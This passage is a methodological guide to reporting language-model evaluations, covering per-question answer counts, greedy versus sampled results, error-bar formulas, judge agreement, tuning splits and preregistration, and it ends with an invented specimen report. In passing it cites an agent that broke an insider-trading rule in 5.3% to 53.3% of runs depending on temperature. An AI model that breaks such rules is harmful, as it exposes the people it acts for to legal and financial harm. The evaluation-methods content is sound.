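A report should state the **number of right answers for each question**. Readers can use these counts to work out the average, pass@k and the share of questions with every answer right, whereas a total gives them only the average. In an example from NIST, 22 language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on questions about whether arguments were valid, but they were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the penguin questions.

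An evaluation report should state both greedy and sampled results. A large gap between them is evidence that the verdict depends on the decoding settings. A small gap is weaker evidence that it does not, because a rate can peak at a temperature between the two, as DeepSeek's did at T = 0.6.

The report should state what control was used. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can calculate what random guessing would score with the same number of samples. For open questions, the evaluator can ask comparable questions about invented people or places or, after unlearning, test a model retrained without the data that was to be forgotten.

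When a verdict is near a threshold, the report should give results for a range of temperatures. A verdict is near a threshold if the threshold lies inside the 95% confidence interval, or if the greedy and sampled results fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose a company will accept an agent that breaks the insider-trading rule less than 10% of the time. DeepSeek would pass with greedy decoding (5.3%) and fail at T = 0.6 (53.3%), so the evaluator should also test the temperatures in between and report all the results.

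Tamba recommends reporting, next to the scores, how often the judge disagrees with itself. A second judge is also useful. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies they both labelled. When Larsen kept only the replies they agreed on, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because some of the excluded replies were probably real borderline cases.

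### How wide the error bars should be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a benchmark score into two parts. One comes from which questions are in the test, and the other from which answers the model happens to give:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/n}{N}$$

Here N is the number of questions and n is the number of samples per question. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the model's success rate across questions. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single answer's score on a given question, averaged over questions. If the answer is right with probability p, the variance for that question is p(1 − p). The standard error is the square root of the result, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

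Suppose a test has 400 questions. The model answers half of them correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so its average is 50%. Each question's success rate is 0.4 away from the average, which makes the between-question variance 0.4², or 0.16. The within-question variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, for both halves. With one sample per question:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.09}{400}} = 0.025$$

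The standard error is therefore 2.5 points. Other designs give these results:

| Questions | Samples per question | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.50 points |
| 400 | 4 | 1,600 | 2.14 points |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.06 points |
| 400 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.00 points |
| 590 | 1 | 590 | 2.06 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.79 points |

Drawing ten samples per question instead of one costs ten times as much and narrows the error bar by less than a fifth. Adding 190 questions would narrow it as much for far less money.

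Sampling more answers to each question is not a substitute for adding questions, because it only reduces the randomness in the answers. Another 400 questions of the same kind might include 210 easy ones and 190 hard ones, which would make the model's expected score 52%. Asking each of those questions a million times would only measure that 52% more precisely.

An evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating the two variances separately. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question average scores, divided by the square root of N. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent understates it, giving 0.79 points instead of the correct 2.06.

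Taking more samples per question helps if the claim covers only the 400 questions in the test. Between-question variance then no longer contributes to the standard error, and ten samples reduce it from 1.5 to 0.5 points. Repeated sampling is also essential for estimating pass@k and how often a behaviour occurs in one scenario.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to narrow the error bars, and Miller warns against it. If each of the 400 questions has a one-token yes-or-no answer, greedy decoding always gets the easy half right and the hard half wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance rises to 0.25, so the standard error is 2.5 points again. The average can change too. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

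The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but some tests include several questions about one passage, or the same question in many languages. Miller found that accounting for these groups of related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a multilingual maths test and three times as large on a reading test. The formula also fails when a behaviour never occurs in the sample, because it then gives an error of zero. In that case, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the behaviour's rate.

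Comparing two models question by question can be more precise than comparing their overall scores, because both usually do badly on the same questions. If each score has a standard error of 2.06 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.9 points when the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated. If the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the question-by-question comparison lowers this to 2.06 points. A five-point lead would be statistically significant only with the smaller standard error. Outsiders can make this comparison only if both evaluators publish their results for each question.

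### Cost, paperwork and convenient settings

Repeated sampling can be expensive, especially for agents that work for hours on one task, but most of the eight items cost almost nothing. The evaluator already knows the settings it chose, the dates and the judge's prompt, and a greedy result needs only one more answer per question. Going by the table, an evaluator measuring an average score should probably spend any remaining money on new questions before taking more than about four samples per question. The network advises a small trial run first, but does not settle what evaluators with little money should prioritize. Someone who can afford only one run can still publish it, as long as the claim is about that run and not about what the model reliably does.

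The objection about paperwork is more serious, because evaluators have not widely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand, as Reuel and colleagues note. The testing software should record the settings instead, since it has to send most of them to the model anyway. Existing converters turn the output of several common testing programs into the shared format. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates error bars from a table of results by question and adjusts them for repeated answers.

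Evaluators could also fill in a fixed template without much thought. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members could not agree on how flexible templates should be. The eight items do not prescribe a layout or require evaluators to publish the test itself. If the questions are dangerous or could leak into training data, the counts can refer to them by number while their text stays private.

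An evaluator can try many settings, report the most convenient, and still fully disclose the final settings. Suppose temperature makes no difference on the 400 questions, and someone tests five temperatures with one sample per question. The best of the five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average, just by chance. Where temperature has a real effect, as it did for DeepSeek, the distortion can be much larger.

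Researchers who use language models to label documents have the same problem. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that small choices, such as which model to use or how to word the prompt, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They warn that labelling is now so easy to repeat that a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the desired result appears.

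One protection is to choose the settings on questions that don't count toward the final score. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of a test for tuning and the rest for the final score, but acknowledges that these percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning. On a small test, this split makes the final score much less precise. Keeping only 100 of the 400 questions for the final score would double the standard error to about 4.1 points.

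Another protection is to fix the settings publicly before the test. A team including Paskov, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo has proposed Prep-Eval, a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. The practice is still rare. In Reuel and colleagues' data, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Evaluators who have not registered a plan can at least report the results for every setting they tried.

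### A specimen report

This example uses the 400-question case with an invented model, Model X. A company wants to know whether Model X answers at least half of questions like these correctly.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average behaviour, on questions of this kind: one sampled answer is right 50% of the time (95% interval 46% to 54%) |
| Model and dates | Model X, version 2.1, through its developer's own service, 1 to 3 December 2026 |
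| Decoding | T = 1, top-p 1, top-k provider default and not visible, no reasoning, limit of 200 tokens |
| Questions and samples | 400 short factual questions, ten answers to each |
| Questions by number of right answers | 0 right: 70; 1: 77; 2: 39; 3: 11; 4: 3; 5: 0; 6: 3; 7: 11; 8: 39; 9: 77; 10: 70 |
| Greedy result | 51% (95% interval 46% to 56%), one answer per question |
| Control | 100 questions about invented people, ten answers to each: 2% of answers right, and at least one right answer on 15 questions |
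| Sweep | 51% at T = 0.3 and 50% at T = 0.7, ten answers per question |
| Judge | Model Y, version 4, T = 0, prompt published with the results; a person checked 100 verdicts and agreed with 97 |
| Choice of settings | Fixed on 20 November 2026, before the first run; no other settings tried |
| Verdict | Unresolved: the required 50% lies inside the interval at every temperature tested |

The counts also let a reader check claims the evaluator did not make. Model X gave at least one right answer to 330 questions (82.5%), more than five right answers to 200 (50%), and ten right answers out of ten to 70 (17.5%). Guessing produced at least one right answer to 15% of the questions about the invented people, so it probably explains only a small part of the 82.5%.
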